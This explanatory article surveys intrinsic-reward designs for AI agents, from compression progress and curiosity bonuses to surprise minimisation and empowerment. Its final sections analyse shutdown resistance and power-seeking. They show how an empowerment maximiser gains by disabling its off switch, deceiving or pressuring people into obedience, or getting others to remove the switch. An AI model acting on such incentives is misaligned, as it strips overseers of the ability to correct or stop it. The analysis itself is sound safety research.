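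The size of the payment depends on when the agent finds the rule. After 6,000 digits the same discovery saves 1,960 bits, because it shortens a longer record. An agent that controls when it learns could therefore earn more by gathering data first and looking for the rule afterwards. Adding up the rewards over a lifetime shows why. For a compressor that encodes observations one at a time,

$$\sum_t r_{\text{int}}(t) = \sum_t c_t - L_T,$$

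where $c_t$ is what each observation cost in bits when it arrived, and $L_T$ is what the whole history costs at the end, including any growth in the compressor. The agent earns most from data that are expensive on arrival and cheap in hindsight. A good experiment produces such data, but so does an encrypted stream whose key turns up later.

### The four parts of the agent

Schmidhuber's design has four components. The first is a predictor or compressor that stores what the agent knows about its history. The second is a learning algorithm that continually improves this model. The third measures each improvement and converts it into reward. The fourth is a controller, trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that maximize expected future reward.

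His example of how they work together is a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn, and each blue box holds a noise generator. The controller needs to discover only the policy of opening the next unopened red box. Although each pattern stops producing reward once the agent knows it, past rewards can thus lead the agent to places it has never visited.

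The design specifies the goal but not how to achieve it, so designers can replace the compressor or the controller with better ones. The controller's task is harder because its rewards fade as the agent learns. The rewards may also arrive long after the actions that led to them, because the compressor learns separately and on its own schedule. In theory, AIXI could serve as the controller, with compression progress as its reward. Schmidhuber also proposes his Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will raise its expected reward.

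The systems he built were much simpler. In the 1991 agent, one neural network predicted what would happen next and another predicted how reliable those predictions were. The agent earned reward when that reliability changed. A system from 1997 to 2002 had two modules that bet against each other. Either could propose a small program as an experiment. If their predictions of the result differed, the system ran the program and transferred reward from the loser to the winner, so a module could gain only from a regularity that its opponent couldn't yet predict.

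Two details of the 2010 paper are relevant to how a stronger agent would behave. Schmidhuber sums the reward until the agent's death, recommends against discounting it, and notes that this objective accounts for any chance to extend the agent's life. He also describes controllers that act on an internal memory. An agent with such a controller could earn reward from number sequences that follow a law it has not met before, without any new observations.

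### Why size and computing time must count

A predictor can eliminate its errors by memorising everything. If the reward counted only errors, an agent could store the 3,000 coin tosses in a table, reduce its errors from 3,000 bits to zero, and be rewarded for the reduction without having learned anything. Schmidhuber therefore counts the size of the predictor as well as its errors, following the principle of *minimum description length*. The table takes 3,000 bits to write down, so storing the tosses earns no reward. If the agent's model is a three-dimensional simulation of a room, the count includes every polygon, and adding a polygon earns reward only if it reduces the errors by more bits than it takes to describe.

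Size alone would still favour programs that are short but hopelessly slow. An agent has to predict the next moment before it arrives, with a limited number of calculations per second. Schmidhuber's fuller measure adds the logarithm of the running time τ:

$$C_{l\tau}(p,h) = C_l(p,h) + \log_2 \tau(p,h).$$

Halving the running time is then worth one bit. Suppose one program encodes a history in 2,040 bits and another needs 2,055 but runs a million times faster. The speedup is worth about 20 bits, so the longer program scores better by about 5 bits. The agent therefore also earns reward for finding a faster way to compute what it already knows.

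Testing every new compressor on the whole history takes more computation as the history grows. Schmidhuber suggests leaving some of this work to occasional "sleep" phases, but the systems he had built checked only parts of the history. He warns that an agent that tests itself only on recent data may not notice that it has got worse on older data.

### When progress on paper is real

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, worked out conditions under which this kind of reward can't exceed real learning. In their version, the reward is the decrease in the agent's average error on a fixed set of test data that it can neither choose nor inspect, and it is negative when the error increases. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward equals the starting error minus the final error, whatever the agent did in between.

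The reward must subtract setbacks as well as add improvements. A model whose error alternates between 2 and 3 makes no lasting progress, but if setbacks aren't subtracted, it earns one unit each time its error falls back to 2, indefinitely. It is equally important to measure progress on data the learner can't train on. Mittal and Gupta found that measured progress was about 40 times larger on the training data than on the sealed test. When a large model could train on a test set of 24 examples, its score appeared to improve by 2.39, while its performance on fresh examples worsened by 1.50 on the same scale.

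They also had a program choose its own training material from 32 families of grid puzzles, 8 of which were pure noise. When rewarded for progress on the sealed test, the program gave 22 per cent of its training to noise and reached an accuracy of 38.7 per cent. When rewarded for prediction error, it gave 50 per cent to noise and reached 33.8 per cent. Sampling all the families evenly gave 37.6 per cent, and a version that never trained on noise reached 39.1 per cent. Progress was the best signal in the comparison, gaining 1.1 points over even sampling, but even the version that never trained on noise gained only 1.5.

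This guarantee doesn't cover Schmidhuber's original reward, because the agent's own actions produce the history it is tested on. Testing on the whole history penalizes the agent for forgetting, but it can still fill that history with material that is easy to make progress on. A sealed test prevents this, but people have to decide what goes into it, so the reward is no longer strictly intrinsic under Belikov's condition, which bars hidden facts from the calculation. The total reward is also finite, because error can't fall below the noise in the test, whereas Schmidhuber's agent can keep gaining reward for as long as it finds new regularities.

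### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber thinks people have this drive too. Newton's law of gravity can be written as a short piece of code that compresses the record of every falling apple, and general relativity saves further bits by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions. He reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving. He thinks artists do the same thing less formally. A listener tires of a song after hearing it twenty times in a row and gets nothing from one whose rhythm and harmony are completely unfamiliar, but enjoys one with a new pattern they can just manage to learn.

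A joke works the same way on a small scale. In Schmidhuber's example, living things are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word takes extra bits to encode because the reader expected another word starting with F. When the reader then sees how it fits, the whole sentence becomes easier to encode, and the reader experiences the few bits saved as fun.

These accounts are suggestive but hard to test. Nobody can measure how many bits a listener's brain needs to encode a song, so almost any preference can be explained by assuming a suitable compressor. Schmidhuber says, for instance, that Schönberg appeals more to people who have studied twelve-tone music because they can find its patterns, but familiarity or pride in the training would predict the same preference. He also excludes pleasure from other sources, such as a song's link to a first kiss. In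 2008 he described his evidence as partly anecdotal and proposed an experiment in which people would report their enjoyment while learning to predict sequences of events, to see whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest. The closest thing to a test that he cites is work by Baldi and Itti, whose related measure predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier models did.

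The claim about machines doesn't depend on the claim about people. Schmidhuber calls his agents simple artificial scientists, and the objective suits that role in some ways, since it makes an agent choose experiments, drop subjects it has mastered, and give up on those where progress takes too much effort. But the reward for finding a regularity depends only on how many bits it saves in the agent's own record. A pattern in the laboratory wallpaper, which the camera films all day, could bring more reward than a physical law that shows up in a single measurement.

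His agents never faced such choices. By his account, they had a few hours of experience in limited artificial worlds, though he thought they might differ from human scientists only in degree. He also assumed that the world is benign enough for curiosity to be useful, while accepting that it can "kill the cat".

### Predicting the next breakthrough

An agent finds out how much it can learn from something only by doing the learning, so compression progress comes too late to guide its choice of what to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study this problem in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They focus on self-improving systems, which generate their own data or tasks and have to choose among them before doing the computation. They redefine interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further effort, and ask whether past progress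 can predict it.

They join the new object to the agent's compressed memory and treat the two as one string $x$. An object can then be interesting because it helps compress the memory further, as a dictionary could for someone with a shelf of foreign books. They consider $K^r(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $r$ steps. As $r$ increases, this length falls in a series of drops, from roughly the length of $x$ down to its Kolmogorov complexity. Each drop is a breakthrough made possible by more computing time. They ask whether someone who has followed the curve up to some value of $r$ can tell if it will drop again.

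Their proofs describe the same curve in terms of models. A model narrows the data down to a set of candidate strings, and an index identifies the right one. A breakthrough occurs when the index shrinks by more than the model grows. In the third stream above, the 40-bit rule cuts the number of possible strings from $2^{3000}$ to $2^{2000}$, so the index shrinks by 1,000 bits. Memorising a digit is not a breakthrough, because it adds one bit to the model and removes one from the index.

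The main result concerns the *stagnation length* $g$, the number of bits by which the search has enlarged its models since the last breakthrough. For data of length $n$,

$$P(\text{another breakthrough}) = 2^{-g + O(\log n)}.$$

This follows from counting the strings of each kind. If the last breakthrough used a model of $m$ bits and brought the whole description down to $k$ bits, the remaining $k - m$ bits are random, and there are about $2^{k-m}$ such strings. A string with a further breakthrough beyond the search limit has at least $g$ more bits taken up by structure, so there are only about $2^{k-m-g}$ of these. If every string of the same length is equally likely, the odds of another breakthrough halve with each extra bit of searching. Ignoring the logarithmic term, they are about one in a thousand for a gap of 10 bits and one in a million for a gap of 20. But for a million bits of data,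 that term may be 20 bits or some multiple of 20, so the formula is of little use until the gap is well beyond that.

Recency matters far more here than the size or number of earlier breakthroughs, whereas many working systems go by how large the latest improvement was. The result also depends on which strings the world is likely to produce, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions:

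- Under the *Length Prior*, the probability of a string depends only on its length, as if a monkey had typed it. A further breakthrough, if one comes, saves about 2 bits on average.
- Under the *Algorithmic Prior*, the monkey types a program and the string is its output, so strings with short programs are more likely. A further breakthrough saves about half of the bits between the search limit and the current description length.
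- Under the *Speed Prior*, slow programs count for less as well. The chance of further progress is close to zero, because any better description would probably have turned up already.

When the current description is 100 bits longer than the limit, a breakthrough is about 99 times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior as under the Length Prior, and the average saving is 25 times as large. The expected progress is therefore 2,475 times as great, but it still falls exponentially with $g$.

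The proofs measure this gap by converting model size into running time with the *busy beaver* function, the longest time a program of a given size can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any computable function. These running times are mostly beyond any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the pattern on three very simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. They ran about 120 million programs on the 2-tag system, which repeatedly deletes two symbols from the front of a word and adds others at the end; 34 million on Rule 110, which updates a row of cells from their neighbours; and 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions. They allowed each program up to 100,000 steps and recorded how the shortest program for each output shrank as the time limit rose.

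In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. This average was highest under the Algorithmic Prior. Under the Speed Prior, it was higher than theory predicts, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

These experiments studied strings, with no agent choosing actions, earning rewards or deciding what to study next, and the Brainfuck programs were at most 11 instructions long. The results support a rule of thumb that, all else being equal, favours the problem that yielded progress most recently. They don't show that an agent following the rule would learn more than one that ignored it, or that real environments resemble the output of random programs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that living things and the weather are different, because each discovery about them opens up new puzzles. For such subjects,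 they expect a long record of progress to be a better guide than how recent the last success was. An agent that judged by recency alone could give up on them too soon.

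## Rewarding an agent for surprise, information or predictability

Schmidhuber moved away from raw prediction error in 1991, but other researchers returned to it once neural networks could handle video. A network that predicts the next observation produces an error at every step, so using that error as a reward takes almost no extra computation. Rewards of this kind rely on surprise being a sign that there is something to learn. Other proposals reward the agent for information gain, which measures the learning itself, and a third group rewards it for avoiding surprise.

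### Prediction error and novelty

Predicting every pixel of the next image is hard and mostly beside the point, since leaves move and the light changes whatever the agent does. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues therefore measured the error on a smaller set of features. They took the features φ from an inverse model, which guesses the agent's action as in the learned estimate of empowerment. Such a model relies mostly on features that the agent's actions affect. Another network predicts the next features, and its squared error is the reward:

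$$r_t = \big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

*Random network distillation* (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2018, rewards novelty without predicting the future. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce the first one's output for each observation the agent makes. The second network's error is small on observations like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. This error serves as a novelty bonus in worlds where counting visits to each state is useless because no image repeats exactly.

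### The noisy television

Both rewards can still leave an agent stuck watching noise, such as a television showing static, because every frame is new and unpredictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* describes this as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty, both of which contribute to a model's prediction error. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from ignorance and shrinks as the agent gathers data, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent gathers.

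Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a small version of the trap in *Curiosity-Critic*. Each of the 900 cells in their grid shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half of the grid have fixed patterns that a model can learn, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern at each visit. The agent starts in the random half, next to the boundary, and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives its model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

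| What earns the reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Error above an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Seldom-visited cells | 5.59 |
| RND applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that rates every pixel as equally likely to be black or white has an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07, on any pattern. The agent that sought prediction error therefore learned almost nothing about the learnable half. Learning a fixed pattern lowers the reward for returning to it, while the reward for static stays the same, so within a few thousand steps the agent was spending all its time in the noise. The two RND results use the same method on different inputs, of which only the pixels contain noise. Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement does well partly because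 the grid has no walls, so an aimless agent soon drifts into the learnable half.

Their own method, in the top row, adds a second network called a critic. The critic estimates how much error will remain on each transition once the model has learned all it can, and the agent earns only the excess:

$$r_t = e(s_t,a_t \mid \theta_t) - \hat e_\infty(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current model. Bhaskara and Wang derive this from a larger goal, which is to reward each update for reducing the model's error on everything the agent has visited so far. Without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel when the rewards are added up. What remains for each visit is the error at the time minus the error on the same transition at the end of training. If the designer assumes that the final error is zero, the formula becomes the plain prediction-error reward. If the designer uses the error after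 one update instead, it becomes a one-step version of learning progress, which did worse than random movement here because a single noisy sample is a poor guide to the floor.

The critic's task is easier than the model's because it only has to learn how hard each cell is to predict. By step 400, its estimate for the noisy cells was within 5 per cent of the true floor. Over the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71 per cent of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for random movement and 95 per cent for a version that was given the true floor from the start.

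*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also uses a second network, but trains it to predict the error that the agent's previous model would have made. The reward is that predicted error minus the current model's error. One test was a driving task in which the agent could choose an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The method explored 76.5 per cent of the possible combinations of position and speed without this action and 67.0 per cent with it. The 2017 feature-based method fell from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent. Features selected for their link to the agent's actions evidently give little protection when one of those actions produces the noise. However, four of the six rival methods explored more than the *Beyond Noisy-TVs* method when there was no noise.

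The method also worked on a harder problem, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are very rare. It began to score after about 20 million steps, while competing methods needed 40 million or more.

### Surprise and information

Information gain, the divergence between an agent's beliefs after an observation and before it, separates knowledge from noise exactly. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, tails would prove it is fair and move the agent's beliefs by 1 bit. Heads would raise the probability of a two-headed coin from a half to two thirds, a change of 0.08 bits. The agent expects heads three times in four, so the first toss yields an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.31 bits.

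The *surprise* of an observation is $-\log_2$ of the probability the agent gave it. Here that is 0.42 bits for heads and 2 bits for tails, or 0.81 on average. Of that average, 0.50 bits are noise and the rest is information, because there is an even chance that the coin is fair, and a fair toss has 1 bit of uncertainty that no knowledge could remove.

| What the agent knows | Average surprise of the next toss | Average information |
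|---|---|---|
| Fair or two-headed, equal odds | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
| The same, after one head | 0.65 bits | 0.32 bits |
| The coin is fair | 1 bit | 0 |
| The coin is two-headed | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise will prefer a coin it knows to be fair, which supplies surprise indefinitely, over one it could learn about. An agent that seeks information will choose the second coin and lose interest once it has nothing left to learn about it. However often it tosses that coin, it can gain only 1 bit of information on average, because its initial uncertainty about the coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

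Computing information gain requires a probability for every hypothesis, which takes a lot of computation when the hypotheses are settings of a large neural network. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes its reward as a substitute that takes less computation. Under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, the paper proves that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. This bounds the reward only from below, so a large reward doesn't guarantee a large gain.

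### Knowledge-seeking agents

AIXI depends on a teacher, because somebody has to supply the rewards that define its tasks. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher and has the single goal of exploring its world as well as possible. It keeps AIXI's weighted mixture of hypotheses,

$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e),$$

where $w(\nu)$ is the agent's current weight on hypothesis ν and $\nu(e)$ is the probability that ν gives to the next observation $e$. Its utility comes from observations that the mixture considers improbable. Aslanides describes two versions, "Square", with utility $-\xi(e)$, and "Shannon", with utility $-\log_2 \xi(e)$.

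This agent has the same weakness in a random world as any other agent that seeks surprise, but the theory concerns deterministic worlds, where every hypothesis predicts a single observation with certainty. If the agent is unsure what it will see, its hypotheses must disagree, and the observation will rule some of them out. Surprise and information are therefore equal. For example, an observation with a probability of one in eight eliminates hypotheses that held seven eighths of the weight, which is 3 bits by either measure. Orseau proved that, for a class of horizons, the agent's performance converges to the best any policy could achieve on the same objective.

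For random worlds, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined an agent that maximises information gain directly. The information gain (IG) it expects from the next observation is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu \,\|\, \xi).$$

Each divergence measures how much one hypothesis's predictions differ from the mixture's. When every hypothesis makes the same predictions about a screen of static, all the divergences are zero and the agent has no reason to watch.

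Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. A reward maximiser such as AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a reward maximiser learns the value of its own policy but in general not the results of the alternatives. Orseau and colleagues also proved that their agent doesn't count noise as information and avoids actions leading to inescapable traps.

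This agent loses reward in a trap because the trap ends the supply of new information. It therefore has a reason to avoid traps it has some evidence for, but not a trap that looks harmless. By contrast, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that, under an assumption about the environment, agents guaranteed to approach the best possible task reward in every environment end up destroyed or incapacitated.

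Small changes to such formulas can have large effects. Leike and Hutter describe two possible worlds that may end before the next observation. One action would show the agent which world it is in, but with a 90 per cent chance that the world ends first. The other produces the same observation in both worlds, with a 50 per cent chance that the world ends first. If the designers forget to rescale the probabilities to allow for endings, the Shannon agent values the useless action more highly, at 0.50 bits compared with 0.43 for the revealing one.

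Like AIXI, these ideal agents cannot be computed exactly. Leike and Hutter proved that, for finite horizons, a program can approximate them by repeatedly revising its choice of action, but it cannot determine when the approximation is close enough. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter stress that these agents are models of rational behaviour and are not claimed to be practical.

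Aslanides's AIXIjs software runs reduced versions of these agents on small grids. In its "Hooked on Noise" demonstration, a tile next to the starting point produces random observations from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything else the agent expects to see. The Square and Shannon agents watch the tile constantly and stop exploring. The information seeker ignores it and explores as usual.

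A separate test used a maze where the only random object was a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. In 200 steps, the information seeker visited 98.8 per cent of the reachable tiles, Square 86.9 per cent and Shannon 72.7 per cent. Aslanides attributes the gap between Square and Shannon to a planner that performed poorly with Shannon's unlimited utility. When the agents already knew the layout and only had to find the dispenser, the information seeker's coverage fell to 77.2 per cent. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so all actions had equal value and it moved at random. The other two stayed at the dispenser because its output was still random.

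An agent with a richer set of hypotheses might never reach that point. Aslanides gives the example of a theory that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Nothing the agent sees before then can rule this theory out.

### Minimising surprise

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, starts from the fact that an organism can survive only within narrow limits. A living fish is nearly always in water, so for a fish the sensations of dry land are improbable. According to Friston's *free energy principle*, living things act to keep this kind of surprise low. An exact calculation of surprise would have to sum over every possible cause of an observation, so the theory uses an upper limit called the free energy:

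$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big) - \log_2 p(o).$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $s$ the hidden state of the world, $q(s)$ the agent's belief about that state, and $p$ the agent's model. The divergence is never negative, so the free energy is never less than the surprise. An agent can reduce the divergence by improving its beliefs, and can reduce the surprise by acting to get observations that are likely under its model.

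The best-known objection to rewarding predictability is that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world. An animal that expects regular meals would find the room more surprising the longer it went without food.

That is a good answer for animals, whose expectations come from evolution. With an artificial agent, someone has to decide where the expectations come from. A designer can turn any reward function $r$ over a finite set of observations into a set of expectations by making $p(o)$ proportional to $2^{r(o)}$. An agent that minimises surprise under that model maximises $r$, so making an agent expect meals amounts to giving it a task. If the agent instead learns its expectations from its own experience, the reward is intrinsic in the strict sense, but an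 agent that stays in the dark room long enough will come to expect it.

In 2019, Glen Berseth and colleagues introduced *surprise-minimising reinforcement learning* (SMiRL), in which agents learn their expectations. The agent keeps a running model of the states it has been in during the current episode. Its reward for each new state is the logarithm of the state's probability under that model. After nine steps in one room and one in another, a model based on simple frequencies would give a reward of −0.15 bits for the first room and −3.32 for the second, so familiar places earn more reward the longer the agent stays.

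Berseth and colleagues argued that dark rooms are rare in worlds with constant disturbances. In Tetris, pieces fall whatever the player does, and the board stays familiar only if the player keeps clearing lines. Their agent learned to clear lines with no separate reward for it. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in a version of the game *Doom*, and a simulated humanoid learned to keep its balance. In a world with no disturbances, the same reward for familiarity favours doing very little.

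Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, rewards recovery from surprise. After each action, the agent tracks whether its prediction errors shrink or grow over the next few steps, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. On the pole-balancing task, with the score hidden from it during training, the agent averaged 243 points, against 81 for an agent that sought prediction error and 62 for RND. Looking several steps ahead also guards against quick fixes. In another simulated task, the agent learned to assign a negative value to an anaesthetic that relieved pain immediately, because of what followed. These are small simulations, and the designer still chose the sign of the reward. Reversing it changed the agent's preferred action every time.

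### How curiosity returns

Friston and colleagues later extended the theory from present observations to plans. In *active inference*, an agent chooses the policy π with the lowest *expected free energy*, which is commonly written as

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s \mid o)\,\|\,q(s)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(o)\big].$$

The first term is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. The second is the surprise it expects under $p(o)$, the distribution that encodes its preferences. The agent will therefore accept one extra bit of expected surprise if it expects to gain more than one extra bit of information by doing so.

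Suppose the doubtful coin lies on a table where observations are on average 0.2 bits more surprising than in the agent's usual room. An agent that looks one toss ahead will go to the table, because the first toss is expected to give it 0.31 bits of information about the coin. If the coin comes up tails, the agent knows it is fair and goes back. If the coin keeps coming up heads, the agent leaves after the third toss, because the next one is expected to give just under 0.2 bits, less than the added surprise of staying. It leaves still thinking there is one chance in nine that the coin is fair.

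Researchers dispute whether this curiosity follows from minimising surprise. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argued in 2020 that the most natural way of extending free energy into the future discourages exploration. On their account, the information term is an addition that can't be derived from the theory.

### Making the world predictable

Learning removes only the surprise that comes from ignorance. Once an agent has an excellent model, it can reduce surprise much further only by changing what it observes. It can move somewhere more predictable or make its surroundings more predictable, as the Tetris agent does when it keeps the board in order. Whether a project is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If building a shelter causes 20 bits of extra surprise now but lowers the later average from 2 bits a step to 0.5, then after 14 steps the shelter has prevented more surprise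 than it caused. An agent that looks thousands of steps ahead would have reason to take on much larger projects.

People are a large source of surprise for any agent that observes them. Someone who chooses each afternoon among eight equally likely activities gives the agent 3 bits of surprise a day, while someone who keeps to a timetable the agent knows gives it none. A capable surprise minimiser would therefore have reason to prefer that people follow fixed routines, and to make them do so by whatever means it had, from persuasion to confinement.

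Giving the agent a fixed model in which people vary doesn't solve this. Suppose the model assigns a 60 per cent probability to a person drinking tea each morning and 40 per cent to coffee. A person who varies in those proportions causes an average of 0.97 bits of surprise a morning, but one who drinks tea every day causes only 0.74. The agent does best when the most probable outcome happens every time. It is indifferent to what people do only if its model assigns the same probability to all the alternatives.

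An agent that minimises surprise might find it easier to retreat from the world than to control it. If it observed only a thermometer, it would have no direct reason to control people's routines, although over a long horizon it would still have to consider whether someone might open a window. It might also tamper with its own senses. Ring and Orseau conclude in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that a delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations, undermines an agent that seeks correct predictions but not one that seeks knowledge. The information term in expected free energy would give a surprise minimiser some reason to leave people free while it studied them, but that reason would weaken as it learned more about them.

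## Why an agent that maximises its own options could come into conflict with people

Concern about machines that seek control began with machines built for other purposes. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. It would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would not need to value power for its own sake to do these things, because being turned off would stop it from winning games and more computing time would help it win more.

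Bostrom generalised the point as the *instrumental convergence thesis*: some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are survival, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent may seek more resources even if its task is modest. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32, as long as it has no better use for them.

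An agent that maximises empowerment doesn't need to reason its way to seeking control, because control is its final goal. It also lacks some of the limits that might hold the paperclip agent back. The paperclip agent might keep checking that it has met its target, but if each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the fifth is worth a ten-thousandth as much as the first, and a tiny penalty for checking would be enough to stop it. Empowerment has no target that an agent could finish reaching. Doubling the number of outcomes the agent can bring about adds one bit, whether it started with 13 or 13 million. Some tasks can end with the machine switching itself off, but an empowerment maximiser never gains by doing so, since being off leaves it with one outcome and zero bits.

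### A switch and a person on the grid

On the open grid, an agent with two moves can reach 13 cells, which gives it 3.70 bits of empowerment. Suppose that one time in ten, somebody turns it off before its first move, whatever it does. "Off" is a single state, distinct from the 13 cells. We can then tell what the agent chose from the outcome only nine times in ten, and the rest of the time the outcome gives no information about the choice, so empowerment falls to 0.9 × 3.70 = 3.33 bits.

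If a person standing on open ground elsewhere carries out any two moves the agent commands, the agent can choose among 13 cells for itself and 13 for the person. That makes 169 combinations, or 7.40 bits. If the person instead goes wherever they like, the agent's empowerment stays at 3.70 bits, because its actions don't affect where the person ends up.

| Situation on open ground | Empowerment |
|---|---|
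| Agent alone | 3.70 bits |
| A switch turns the agent off one time in ten | 3.33 bits |
| Only the agent can press the switch | 3.81 bits |
| With a person who moves independently | 3.70 bits |
| With a person who obeys nine times in ten and otherwise goes to a random cell | 6.63 bits |
| With a person who always obeys | 7.40 bits |
| With a person who always obeys, and the one-in-ten switch | 6.66 bits |

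An agent that chose between states by their empowerment would disable the switch if it could, for a gain of 0.37 bits, because it loses bits when it can't control whether somebody presses the switch. It would keep a switch that it alone controlled, which would give it a fourteenth outcome. A threat of shutdown also doesn't always reduce its empowerment over the two steps. If somebody turns the agent off only when it enters one particular cell two moves away, "off" replaces that cell as the thirteenth outcome, and empowerment stays at 3.70 bits.

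The incentive to control the person is ten times as large, at 3.70 bits. Reliable obedience is also worth more than unreliable obedience, so the agent would have a reason to train, pressure or deceive the person into complying every time. It could also gain from milder forms of control, such as being able to lock the door of the person's room from a distance. If the person always leaves when the door is open, the lock adds one bit. If they leave only half the time, it adds 0.32 bits. The agent gets these bits for being able to lock the door, whether or not it ever does. Threats, payment and polite requests all add the same number of bits if they work equally well.

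These figures assume that the agent knows how the person and the switch behave, that the person's position counts as part of the state, and that nobody blocks anyone else's movement. They also assume that the agent can give a command with each move. Without that ability, it would have only 25 two-step action sequences, and its empowerment could not exceed 4.64 bits however many people obeyed it. Combining five moves with five commands at each step gives 625 sequences and a ceiling of 9.29 bits.

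The ceiling weakens part of the argument. If the state includes a reliable log of everything the agent has done, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and the agent is already at the ceiling of 9.29 bits. Gaining control of a person or anything else then adds nothing, unless it brings new kinds of action or makes the log more secure. But the switch would still cut the total to 8.36 bits. Designers who counted the agent's own records as part of the state would therefore remove much of its direct reason to control people, but not its reason to stop them from turning it off.

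A ban on touching the switch might not be enough. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro suggests that a system averse to changing its own code might build other agents to run the changed code for it. Similarly, an agent averse to touching its switch could persuade someone else to remove the switch.

### POWER and the theorem about it

Omohundro and Bostrom gave informal arguments. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis for agents that act optimally. They measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, across many goals it might have:

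$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions $R$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of state $s$ to an agent that pursues $R$ perfectly with discount factor γ. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

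If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can go straight to any of $n$ states and stay there has a POWER of $n/(n+1)$, the expected size of the largest of $n$ such numbers. That is 0.929 for 13 states and 0.994 for 169. Going from 13 states to 169 would gain an agent with an ordinary goal only 7 per cent on average, but it would double an empowerment maximiser's score. The ordinary agent would gain much more if a few rare states were enormously better than the rest.

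The theorem concerns what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues define this by considering every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states. One choice tends to be optimal over another if, for any starting reward function, it is optimal in at least as many of these rearrangements. For example, an agent might have to settle in one of three states, one of which is "off", with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The "off" state gets the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four.

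The general result is about agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. It compares two sets of long-run behaviours, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle, and has two conditions:

- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger.
- Any other long-run behaviour that could be uniquely best for some reward function avoids all the states used by both sets.

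Optimal agents then tend to end up in the larger set. They therefore tend not to stay forever in any particular state when they could settle in others, which means they tend to avoid irreversible shutdown. A related result holds at every discount factor, but it requires a closer match between the futures that two actions make possible.

These results assume a finite, fully observable environment and an exactly optimal policy. Even then, the optimal action does not always lead to more POWER. In one of the paper's examples, going north gives access to three final states, and going north-east gives access to only two of them. North has more POWER, at 3/4 compared with 2/3, but it is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for an agent whose best final state is one of the two shared ones. An empowerment maximiser with a long enough horizon would always go north, because that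 gives it 1.58 bits of empowerment instead of 1.

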